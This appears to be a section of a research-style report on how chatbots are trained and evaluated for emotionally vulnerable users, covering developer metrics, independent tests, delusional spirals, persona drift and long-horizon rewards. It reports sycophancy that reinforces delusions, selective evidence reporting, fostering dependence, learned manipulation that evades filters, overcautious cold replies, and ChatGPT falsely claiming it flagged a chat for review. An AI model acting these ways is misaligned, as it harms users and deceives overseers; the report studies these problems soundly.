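Twenty members of the public, aged 15 to 60, then ranked answers from six models to a sample of 100 questions. They ranked Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time and the runner-up, the same Qwen model before this training, first 16.3% of the time. (The paper's conclusion describes this as "nearly four times higher", but the ratio is 2.7.) On questions from an older dataset, the lead was smaller, with Empathy-R1 ranked first 37.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 28.0%.

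The raters judged fluency, comfort, practical advice and whether the answer identified the person's problem. They were not the people who had asked for help, and their instructions did not mention harmful advice or unjustified agreement. The researchers compared the training stages only by automatic measures such as word overlap with human answers, so the human rankings don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

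### OpenAI's training on distress and reliance

Commercial developers have more data and more clinicians, but publish less about their methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 made that October. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. It then used them to train the model and measure the result. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed by writing ideal replies, rating or analysing the models' replies, or advising on the approach. The announcement doesn't name a training algorithm, so we can't compare its effects with those of DPO or Empathy-R1's method.

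OpenAI targets a fairly narrow kind of reliance, distinguishing healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. In the company's example, a user prefers talking to AI over people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them, and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. The question could help the user understand why they avoid people, but it also invites them to keep talking to the model.

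The table shows two kinds of results, both from difficult test conversations. Automated graders compared the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while clinicians compared it with GPT-4o.

| Area | Compliant replies, August GPT-5 | Compliant replies, October GPT-5 | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
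| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Targeted training probably caused much of the rise in the automated scores. Most of the other categories in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* changed much less in the same update. For example, the score for threatening harassment rose from 65.3% to 70.6%, and the score for extremism fell slightly.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated graders did. In the automated grading, poor replies about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, but the clinicians found a reduction of only 39%. Their reduction would be expected to be larger, because they compared the new model with an older baseline. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that GPT-5 had already reduced poor replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The two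 tests may have used different conversations. But OpenAI's training and its graders also drew on the same guides, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guides in ways that clinicians valued less. In the experiments with simulated users, models similarly learned manipulative behaviour that the filters missed.

Test selection also favours the newer model. OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the test covers the old models' weaknesses but may miss the new model's. Stanford researchers met a related problem with DelusionEval, which replays real users' conversations to models. Most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o, but when the researchers ran GPT-4o on them again, it produced far fewer of the harmful behaviours. They had selected harmful conversations, so even an unchanged model was likely to do better the second time. Missing system prompts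 and memories may also explain some of the difference.

Clinicians also disagreed about what a good reply is. Two clinicians judging the same reply agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, two raters who guessed would agree 50% of the time. Adjusted for that, the clinicians' agreement was roughly 0.42 to 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 97% score for reliance therefore means that replies nearly always followed OpenAI's guide, not that 97% of clinicians would approve of them.

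### Later models and the 99% figure

OpenAI has since moved to tests in which a simulated user responds to the model over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the share of the model's messages that complied with policy. It tests the models without ChatGPT's separate safeguards.

| Area | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
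| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The June update greatly improved the self-harm score, but about half of that gain disappeared with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that the fall is statistically significant but says a trial with users showed no increase in undesirable replies. Developers evidently can't assume that a new model will keep an earlier model's improvements.

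These percentages are per message, not per conversation. If violations were independent of each other, a compliance rate of 96.7% would leave 71% of ten-reply conversations without any violations, and a rate of 90.1% would leave 35%. Violations probably cluster in the same conversations, so more conversations would have none.

Digital Trends, summarising reporting by the Wall Street Journal, gives a higher figure. OpenAI said that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. The article doesn't name the models, and none of the self-harm scores in the table reaches 99%, so the figure may describe a later model or a different test.

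OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting later requests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in long conversations increased by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so the 50% increase could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. This work covered acute danger, not emotional reliance.

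For teenagers, OpenAI adds safety data that trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. In tests with difficult examples, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the teenage standard for emotional reliance 92.1% of the time. The previous model scored 93.7%, but OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant.

### Anthropic's work on personal guidance

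Anthropic targeted social sycophancy. In a study of a million Claude conversations, it found that Claude often took the user's side in relationship disputes. According to the Hindustan Times, the study also found that Claude helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. Acting on such a reply could embarrass the user and perhaps frighten the other person.

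Anthropic used the findings to improve its training. It then reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and that Opus 4.8 was even less sycophantic. Anthropic measured the change itself. Successive versions differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction this training caused.

OpenAI similarly claims that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. Neither company's figure measures whether the models became better at comforting people, and a model could score low on sycophancy by being curt.

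### What independent tests found

Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London tested how five models respond to a user with delusions. They gave every model the same escalating conversation, cut to three lengths, and human raters coded the replies for risk and safety. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) reports that the models fell into two groups, with GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro in the more dangerous one. GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends.

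This supports OpenAI's account of its progress, at least on delusions. It also suggests that newer models don't automatically improve in this way, since Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro came out long after GPT-4o. Giving every model the same history makes the comparison fair, but a model that had challenged the delusion at the start might never have reached the conversation's later stages.

Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, ran a much larger test. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Transluce made its judgements independently, but the test relies partly on information that the developers chose to provide.

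Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. According to Digital Trends, GPT-5.6 Sol also did better in Transluce's research at not supporting possible delusions or fostering unhealthy reliance on the chatbot. This is some outside evidence that models have improved on dependence as well as on acute danger.

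However, most models were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Replies also increasingly mixed helpful and harmful content. For example, a model might urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note. Transluce counts this as an improvement because earlier models more often produced the harmful content without expressing concern. But a grader who looks only for a hotline number would overestimate how safe these replies are.

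Models still struggle with subtle signs of risk. The company Mpathic tested six models, including GPT-5.2, on 300 role plays about suicide. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the role plays, which each lasted 10 to 15 turns. The models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness. Longer conversation histories can also still make a newer model's replies worse. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when the researchers included more of the earlier conversation.

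The Center for Countering Digital Hate reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-5. It sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, and found that GPT-5 was more likely to give harmful responses and to continue risky conversations (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). The findings may differ partly because the tests covered different topics and model versions. A model could become better at handling delusions while still giving dangerous details about dieting. The researchers also counted a willingness to continue the conversation as a fault, which is questionable when the user needs to talk.

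### What do we know about live use?

All of these independent tests use simulated users, role plays, fixed prompts or replayed conversations. The evidence from live use comes from the developers. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of its guides by 65% for both severe mental health symptoms and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Anthropic's study also began with real conversations, and OpenAI's trial of GPT-5.6 Sol involved real users.

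Rare conversations are hard to measure. OpenAI estimated that one in 10,000 messages showed possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. Suppose a detector catches 80% of these messages and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. In every 10,000 messages, it would flag about 0.8 real cases and 10 false ones. More than 90% of the flagged messages would come from people who were not in such an emergency, so a fall in poor replies to flagged messages could mostly reflect changes in the replies these people received.

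OpenAI hasn't published its detector's error rates alongside these estimates, so the numbers here are only illustrative. The company says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

Even a small failure rate affects many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If that share still applied to the more than 900 million weekly users Digital Trends reports, it would be about 1.35 million people.

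### When caution becomes cold

A model's safety score can improve because training has made its replies more emotionally distant. The policy scores for GPT-5.6 Sol measure only whether a reply broke the rules. A model that answered every sad message with the same sentence and a hotline number might score close to 100%, although many of its replies would be unempathetic.

A chatbot can also do harm by withdrawing from a conversation after someone mentions suicidal thoughts. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that the person may feel dismissed or abandoned, and that this may discourage them from seeking further help.

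Developers may still have good reasons to offer a hotline to many people who don't need one. Suppose that missing a crisis is ten times as bad as making a needless referral, and that the user is in crisis with probability $q$. Offering the number is then worthwhile if

$$10q > 1 - q$$

or $q > 1/11$, about 9%. Among users right at that threshold, ten out of eleven would receive a referral they didn't need. If the reward ignores needless referrals altogether, the best policy is to give the number to everyone. The upset users who asked Llama 8B medical questions and received crisis contacts may have met a crude form of this behaviour.

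Frequent referrals don't guarantee that the right people get them. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a test of OpenAI's health product in which crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but not in some higher-risk ones. Users who have learned to ignore a crisis line number may also ignore it when they need it.

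Length and format can make a correct reply feel scripted. In OpenAI's example for delusional beliefs, a terrified user thinks that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear, says clearly that nothing can steal thoughts, and suggests people to call. The reply has several headed sections, a five-step grounding exercise, and two bulleted lists. Some people would find this structure calming, but others might find it impersonal when they had asked for help.

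OpenAI tested whether giving its model short notes about earlier signs of danger affected everyday chats. Users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show how a distressed person experiences a more cautious model.

### Can a model be empathetic and safe?

*ETHICMIND* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, describes a tension between empathy and safety. A highly empathetic reply may endorse a harmful belief or intention, while rigid safety rules can make a reply detached or dismissive. In the paper's example, a user has witnessed an overdose and feels numb and morally conflicted. A chatbot trained to give socially responsible replies answers that it is wrong to keep quiet and let others suffer. The principle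 is sound, but someone in shock could easily hear it as blame.

Before each reply, their system makes the model identify the user's emotion and the kind of ethical risk, and write down a few relevant moral rules of thumb. The model then plans and writes its response. This involves no retraining. The researchers tested the system on 298 conversations, using GPT-4o to score the replies. Removing one component at a time shows how the two aims interact.

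| Model | Version | Ethical guidance | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Full system | 6.67 | 7.31 |
| | No rules of thumb | 5.92 | 7.46 |
| | No emotion analysis | 6.57 | 6.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Full system | 7.03 | 7.45 |
| | No rules of thumb | 6.58 | 7.64 |
| | No emotion analysis | 7.06 | 7.00 |
| GPT-4o | Full system | 7.31 | 7.35 |
| | No rules of thumb | 6.82 | 7.32 |
| | No emotion analysis | 6.98 | 6.98 |

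In both Llama models, the moral rules improved ethical guidance but slightly reduced empathy. In GPT-4o, they improved guidance without reducing empathy. All three models also scored higher on both qualities with the full system than with an ordinary prompt asking for ethical and sensitive replies. So although the two qualities can conflict, it seems possible to improve both.

Three human annotators mostly agreed with the automatic scores. They preferred the full system to ordinary GPT-4o in 70.5% of conversations and ordinary GPT-4o in 19.8%. With Llama 3 8B, the margin was narrower, at 52.7% to 39.9%. The system also made Llama slightly worse at harmless conversations, which suggests that looking for moral risk can make ordinary chats worse. With GPT-4o, the system uses about 1,570 tokens per turn instead of about 205.

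The simulated users in this test could not really react to the replies. Another model paraphrased each user message from an existing conversation, keeping its original intent, so a cold reply could never make the user stop confiding. The test can show which replies judges prefer, but not which would keep a frightened person talking.

Deng and colleagues suggest teaching a lighter component to reproduce the system's analysis and planning. A developer could also build DPO pairs that prefer the system's best replies and reject both lectures that ignore the user's feelings and sympathetic replies that endorse a harmful plan. For the nursing student, one rejected reply would tell her to stop blaming her examiner, and another would agree that he was biased against her. These pairs would train the model on the distinction missing from the pairs of opposite emotions.

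## Can training take account of harm that builds up over many conversations?

Training on preference pairs that reject both lectures and flattery still evaluates each reply separately. Suppose the nursing student writes to the model every night for a month, and each reply makes her 3% less likely to phone a friend. A filter that blocks only replies with an effect of 5% or more would allow all thirty. After the month, she would be 60% less likely to phone, since $0.97^{30} \approx 0.40$. Help Net Security compares this kind of harm to slow computer intrusions, which avoid detection by keeping each action small.

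### Scoring a reply and scoring what follows

Ordinary preference tuning raises $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]$, the average reward of a single reply. The model gets no credit or blame for what its reply does to the user's next message, because that message plays no part in the score. A reward on the user's later state would instead maximise

$$J_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u(s_T)]$$

where $s_T$ is the user's state after $T$ exchanges and $u$ scores it, for example by how lonely she is or whether she still sees her friends.

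This creates a credit-assignment problem, because the score arrives once and the developer has to work out which replies earned it. The simplest learning rule moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$(u(s_T) - \bar{u}) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average outcome. Every reply gets the same multiplier. If the student ends the month lonelier than average, training makes all the month's replies less likely, including the good ones.

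The errors average out, but only over many conversations. Suppose 200 replies contribute equally and independently to the outcome, and nothing else affects it. The correlation between one reply's contribution and the outcome is then $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07, and it takes roughly 800 complete conversations to distinguish that from zero. A real student's loneliness also depends on her exams, her friends and her health, so the true number would be much larger.

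### How a belief can escalate

In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe a feedback loop that per-reply scoring misses. (Psychiatrists use *folie à deux* for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.) A user expresses a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. The user becomes more confident and says so, and the chatbot bases its next reply on a conversation that now includes these messages. The chatbot's parameters don't change, but its replies adapt to a conversation that is increasingly about the suspicion.

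The researchers simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini playing both sides. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot had one of six characters, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. Some of this effect came from the instructions, and a model playing a paranoid employee is weak evidence about how a paranoid person thinks.

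*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who makes no reasoning errors. She starts out undecided between a true and a false claim and updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion picked at random in proportion to her current beliefs. The bot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one.

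An impartial bot picks one at random. A sycophantic bot picks whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, inventing it if necessary. The bot is sycophantic in a proportion $\pi$ of rounds, but the user assumes it is always impartial. Each report multiplies her odds in favour of the side it supports by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the false claim once the reports for it outnumber those against it by twelve, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

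They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of $\pi$. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot but happened in half of the conversations with a bot that was always sycophantic. Spirals were already significantly more common at $\pi = 0.1$ than with the impartial bot. A bot that made up random evidence also misled people, but less often, because its inventions didn't follow the user's opinions.

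Preventing the bot from inventing evidence reduced the spirals but did not end them. The paper's settings make it possible to work out why. Let $b$ be the user's confidence in the false claim. If she states it, a truthful but always sycophantic bot can find real evidence for it 64% of the time, since both pieces support the truth only $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the time. If she states the true claim, the bot reports evidence for the false one only when it has nothing else, which is 16% of the time. So the chance that she hears evidence for the false claim is

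$$0.64\,b + 0.16\,(1-b)$$

While she is undecided, this chance is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. Once $b$ passes about 0.71, the chance exceeds one half, and each further report makes her more wrong on average. A few unlucky early rounds can push $b$ past that point. A grader that checked each message for accuracy would pass all of them.

Telling the user that the bot might be sycophantic helped more. It made spirals much rarer, and they became less common as $\pi$ rose above 0.5, because constant agreement is easy to notice. When the user knew about the risk and the bot was truthful, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot once $\pi$ reached 0.2. A truthful bot was more dangerous for this user than one that made things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect statistically.

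Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That seems right for reasoning ability but not for circumstances, because the simulated user gets evidence only from the bot and never leaves the conversation. A real person can ask a friend or look something up, which is one reason replies that isolate people are worrying.

### Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT

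Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced in May 2025 that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the world's fate depended on him. His conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words over 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini.

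Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to study emotional well-being. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming Brooks's uniqueness. Those figures come from one sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

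Some cumulative harm may be detectable by counting ordinary per-message labels across a conversation. One message that agrees with a user is unremarkable, but more than 170 out of 200 is a pattern. A developer could penalise a high count in training without tracing the harm to any one reply. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but hadn't connected them to the rest of its safety process. However, these figures have no comparison group, and a long, useful conversation about gardening might also contain a lot of agreement.

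When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do, as Adler (2025) explains in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, and one reply encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any response that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic". Each thumbs-down would have applied to a single message, but Brooks was complaining about three weeks of messages.

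Adler also suggests nudging users to end long chats and start new ones. A new chat removes the text that feeds the loop, but the user may still hold the belief, and the chatbot's memory feature might bring back some of the old material. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since begun encouraging users to take breaks.

### Drift in emotional conversations

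A model's own behaviour can also change during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and recorded its internal activations. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers in its trained character, minus its average activation across the roles. A low value on this axis during a reply means the model has slipped out of that character.

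Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. All three models stayed in character when helping with code or writing, but drifted out of character in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. These measurements mostly don't fit the gradual loss of control that the word "drift" suggests. The build-up may instead be mainly in the user's messages, as in the feedback loop, with each reply helping to produce a more vulnerable or more insistent message.

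The researchers reduced the harm without any training. Their method, activation capping, changes the model's activations $h$ while it is writing:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ is a minimum value. The formula raises activations that fall below the minimum back to it and leaves the rest unchanged. On 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful character, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

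The evidence from emotional conversations is much thinner, because it consists of single case studies. In one, a simulated user withdrew from other people and Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever". In another, Llama's reply endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen's reply gently suggested contact with other people, and Llama's recognised the signs of serious distress. These cases show that capping can help, but they are too few to show how often it does.

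Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves a model towards the Assistant character but ties it only loosely to that character. They leave stronger methods, such as steering the model during training to prevent drift, to future work.

### Rewards that look ahead

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, changed when the rater gives the score. Someone rating advice straight after a conversation has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let $U$ be the value to the user of what follows when the state of the world is $s$. The two kinds of score are

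$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U(s,z)]$$

where $b$ is what the user believes about the world and $P_W$ is the estimate of a separate simulation. A model can raise the first score by making the user too optimistic. It can't raise the second that way, because the simulation doesn't take the model's claims into account.

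The researchers tested this on shopping advice. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and decided what to buy. It rated the conversation either immediately or after learning whether the product met the customer's needs. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on each kind of rating. Then 200 people used the resulting chatbots in ten shopping scenarios.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
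|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so an immediate rating could not have distinguished them. Differences were small on a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

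Hindsight ratings correct a bad prediction only if the user eventually sees how things turned out. That is harder with emotional harm than with a television that has the wrong resolution. The method assumes that the user's underlying preferences stay the same, but dependence can change what a person wants. A student who has come to prefer the model to her friends might look back on the month and give it five out of five. In Anthropic's study of rated conversations, ratings likewise stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

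*CollabLLM* (2025) deals more directly with credit assignment. To score a reply, it simulates ways the conversation might continue and averages a score for the whole exchange:

$$\mathrm{MR}(y_t) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid x_t, y_t)}\left[R^*(x_t, y_t, f \mid g)\right]$$

Here $f$ is a simulated continuation, $g$ is the user's goal and $R^*$ scores the complete conversation. A developer can start several replies from the same point, so any difference in their average scores must come from the replies or from chance. Using the same starting point removes much of the noise in the 200-reply example.

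The amount of computation grows quickly, though. Testing four replies to a single message, with ten continuations of five exchanges each, requires 200 simulated exchanges. Even then, the reward covers only the next five exchanges, while the nursing student's trouble takes a month to develop. The goal $g$ must also be chosen carefully. If it is to feel better tonight, a reply that takes her side may score well over the whole conversation.

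### Trials that follow people for weeks

Both methods need some evidence of what happens to people. In 2025, OpenAI and MIT ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. According to Dohnány and colleagues' summary, this trial and a companion study found that heavy use was associated with more loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. But people chose how much to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

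*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. Researchers there made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. The versions ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

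The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Yes |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Yes |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 | Yes |
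| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Yes |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 | No |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 | No |

The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those developers use in training overestimate how much people will like such a model later. Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking version, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to it.

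For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 among people who also discuss emotional topics. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis.

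People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to political ones, a bigger gap than the model's manner produced. Part of this gap comes from how reliance was measured, which included things like acting on the model's advice. The emotional-topic group also had slightly worse emotional health at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats mostly had no detectable effect.

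These results pose a problem for training on long-term outcomes. A reward based on how much users like the system after four weeks would still favour the relationship-seeking versions, though by a smaller margin. A reward based on emotional or social health would be almost the same for all versions. Signs of attachment did differ, but a developer would have to decide how much attachment is too much.

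Small effects also make such trials too slow to use as a training signal. To reliably detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two models, a simple trial would need about 6,000 people per model, though adjusting for their starting scores would reduce that number. Developers could more realistically use trials to choose between finished models, or to find early signs of later harm that they could then use to reward or penalise replies in training.

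### Can simulated users stand in for vulnerable people?

Developers can use simulated users to test a month of conversations in an afternoon. The shopping experiment gives some reason to trust them, since training on simulated ratings helped real people make better decisions. But those customers had clear requirements and no emotional stake in the conversation.

Someone in a crisis is harder for a model to imitate. Dohnány and colleagues point out that psychosis and mania can produce unusual patterns of language, and that models are less reliable on text unlike their training data. That should affect a model playing the patient as much as one replying to the patient. Lu and colleagues had people inspect their simulated conversations and found the same drift when three different models played the user, but still recommend repeating the experiment with humans.

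A simulator also needs to be more accurate for training than for testing. A test can still be useful if its simulated users are slightly too easily comforted, because the error affects every model in a similar way. Training would reinforce replies that exploit the error. For example, if simulated users always cheer up when given a hotline number, a model will learn to give one.

Researchers could test simulated users against Kirk and colleagues' trial by running them through the same five versions for twenty sessions. They could then see whether the simulated users, like the trial's participants, tire of the warmest versions, become sadder at parting and attach most strongly to a moderate version. A simulator that reproduced these results would be more credible for ordinary adults, whom the trial sampled, but not necessarily for people with psychosis or severe depression.

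For those people, the closest available evidence is transcripts such as Brooks's. A researcher could give a simulator the first half of a conversation and compare its next messages with what the person wrote. However, Brooks was answering a chatbot that agreed with him almost every time, so the transcript can't show how he would have responded if ChatGPT had questioned the formula on the first day.

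## How can harmful habits carry over from one model to the next?

A conversation like Brooks's can affect other people if a developer later trains a model on the transcript. Developers also use older models to write examples for newer ones, fine-tune finished models for new purposes, and sometimes keep an old model running because its users object to losing it. Each of these practices could pass on a habit such as flattery or possessiveness. But researchers have mostly tested them by measuring sycophancy, refusals of harmful requests or a preference for particular animals, so there is little direct evidence about emotional harm.

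### How a small fault could grow

Suppose a developer makes each new model by tuning the last one, and every round favours the same fault by the same reward gap $\Delta$. As in the comparison of training stages, each round adds $\beta\Delta$ to the fault's log-odds, so $k$ rounds add $k\beta\Delta$.

In the table, $\beta\Delta = 1$ and the fault, such as telling users that their friends don't understand them, initially appears in 2% of replies.

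| Rounds of tuning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with the fault | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% |

The first round adds only three percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. The fourth adds 24.

The calculation assumes that all faulty replies earn the same extra reward and that nobody intervenes between rounds. If the developer returns to the original base model each time and uses data unaffected by the later models, the rate of faulty replies starts each round at 2% and never passes 5%. A penalty on faulty replies equal to their extra reward keeps the rate at 2%. The extra reward might also shrink without intervention if raters tire of seeing the habit so often.

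Filtering has to be fairly thorough to work. Suppose each new model first learns from the previous model's replies, after a filter removes a share $f$ of the faulty ones. The log-odds of a faulty reply then change by $\beta\Delta + \log(1-f)$ in each round. If the filter removed half the faulty replies, the fault rate would still reach 6.5% after four rounds. The filter would have to remove about 63% to stop the growth.

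### Reusing conversations with a deployed model

Imitation alone needn't make a fault more common, because a model that matched its training data perfectly would reproduce a fault found in 2% of replies at the same rate. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied systems in which interactions with one model become training data for the next. These systems were more stable when the model's outputs behaved like random samples from its training data, which isn't the case for a model that always gives its most probable answer. If 60% of the replies in its data take the user's side and 40% question it, such a model might take the user's side every time, and those conversations would give its successor no other kind of reply to learn from. Their experiments covered image classification, labelling roles in pictures and generating text, but not emotional support.

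Developers also choose which replies to use for training, and this choice can favour a fault much as a reward does. For *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta took prompts from recent user conversations and had its models write several replies to each. A reward model picked the best reply, and Meta used it for fine-tuning if its score was high enough. Predictions of whether the user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up also helped rank the replies. Faults could return through the conversations, although they did not simply build up in the parameters from version to version, because Meta started supervised fine-tuning from Llama 3.1 70B.

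A model may copy and amplify the style of earlier turns in the conversations it is trained on, as developers concluded from an experiment with emojis. They removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so it could not reward them directly, and then ran 120 steps of reinforcement learning on existing conversations. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. However, the reward model may also have favoured wording that often comes with emojis, so a matching run on conversations without emojis would have made the developers' explanation more convincing.

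A chatbot that told users it would be lost without them could plausibly pass on that habit in the same way, because its successor would train on conversations that included its messages. But the evidence for this route comes from emojis, not emotional harm. The main characteristics that Meta's developers tracked, such as reply length, positive sentiment and preachiness, did not include dependence or distress.

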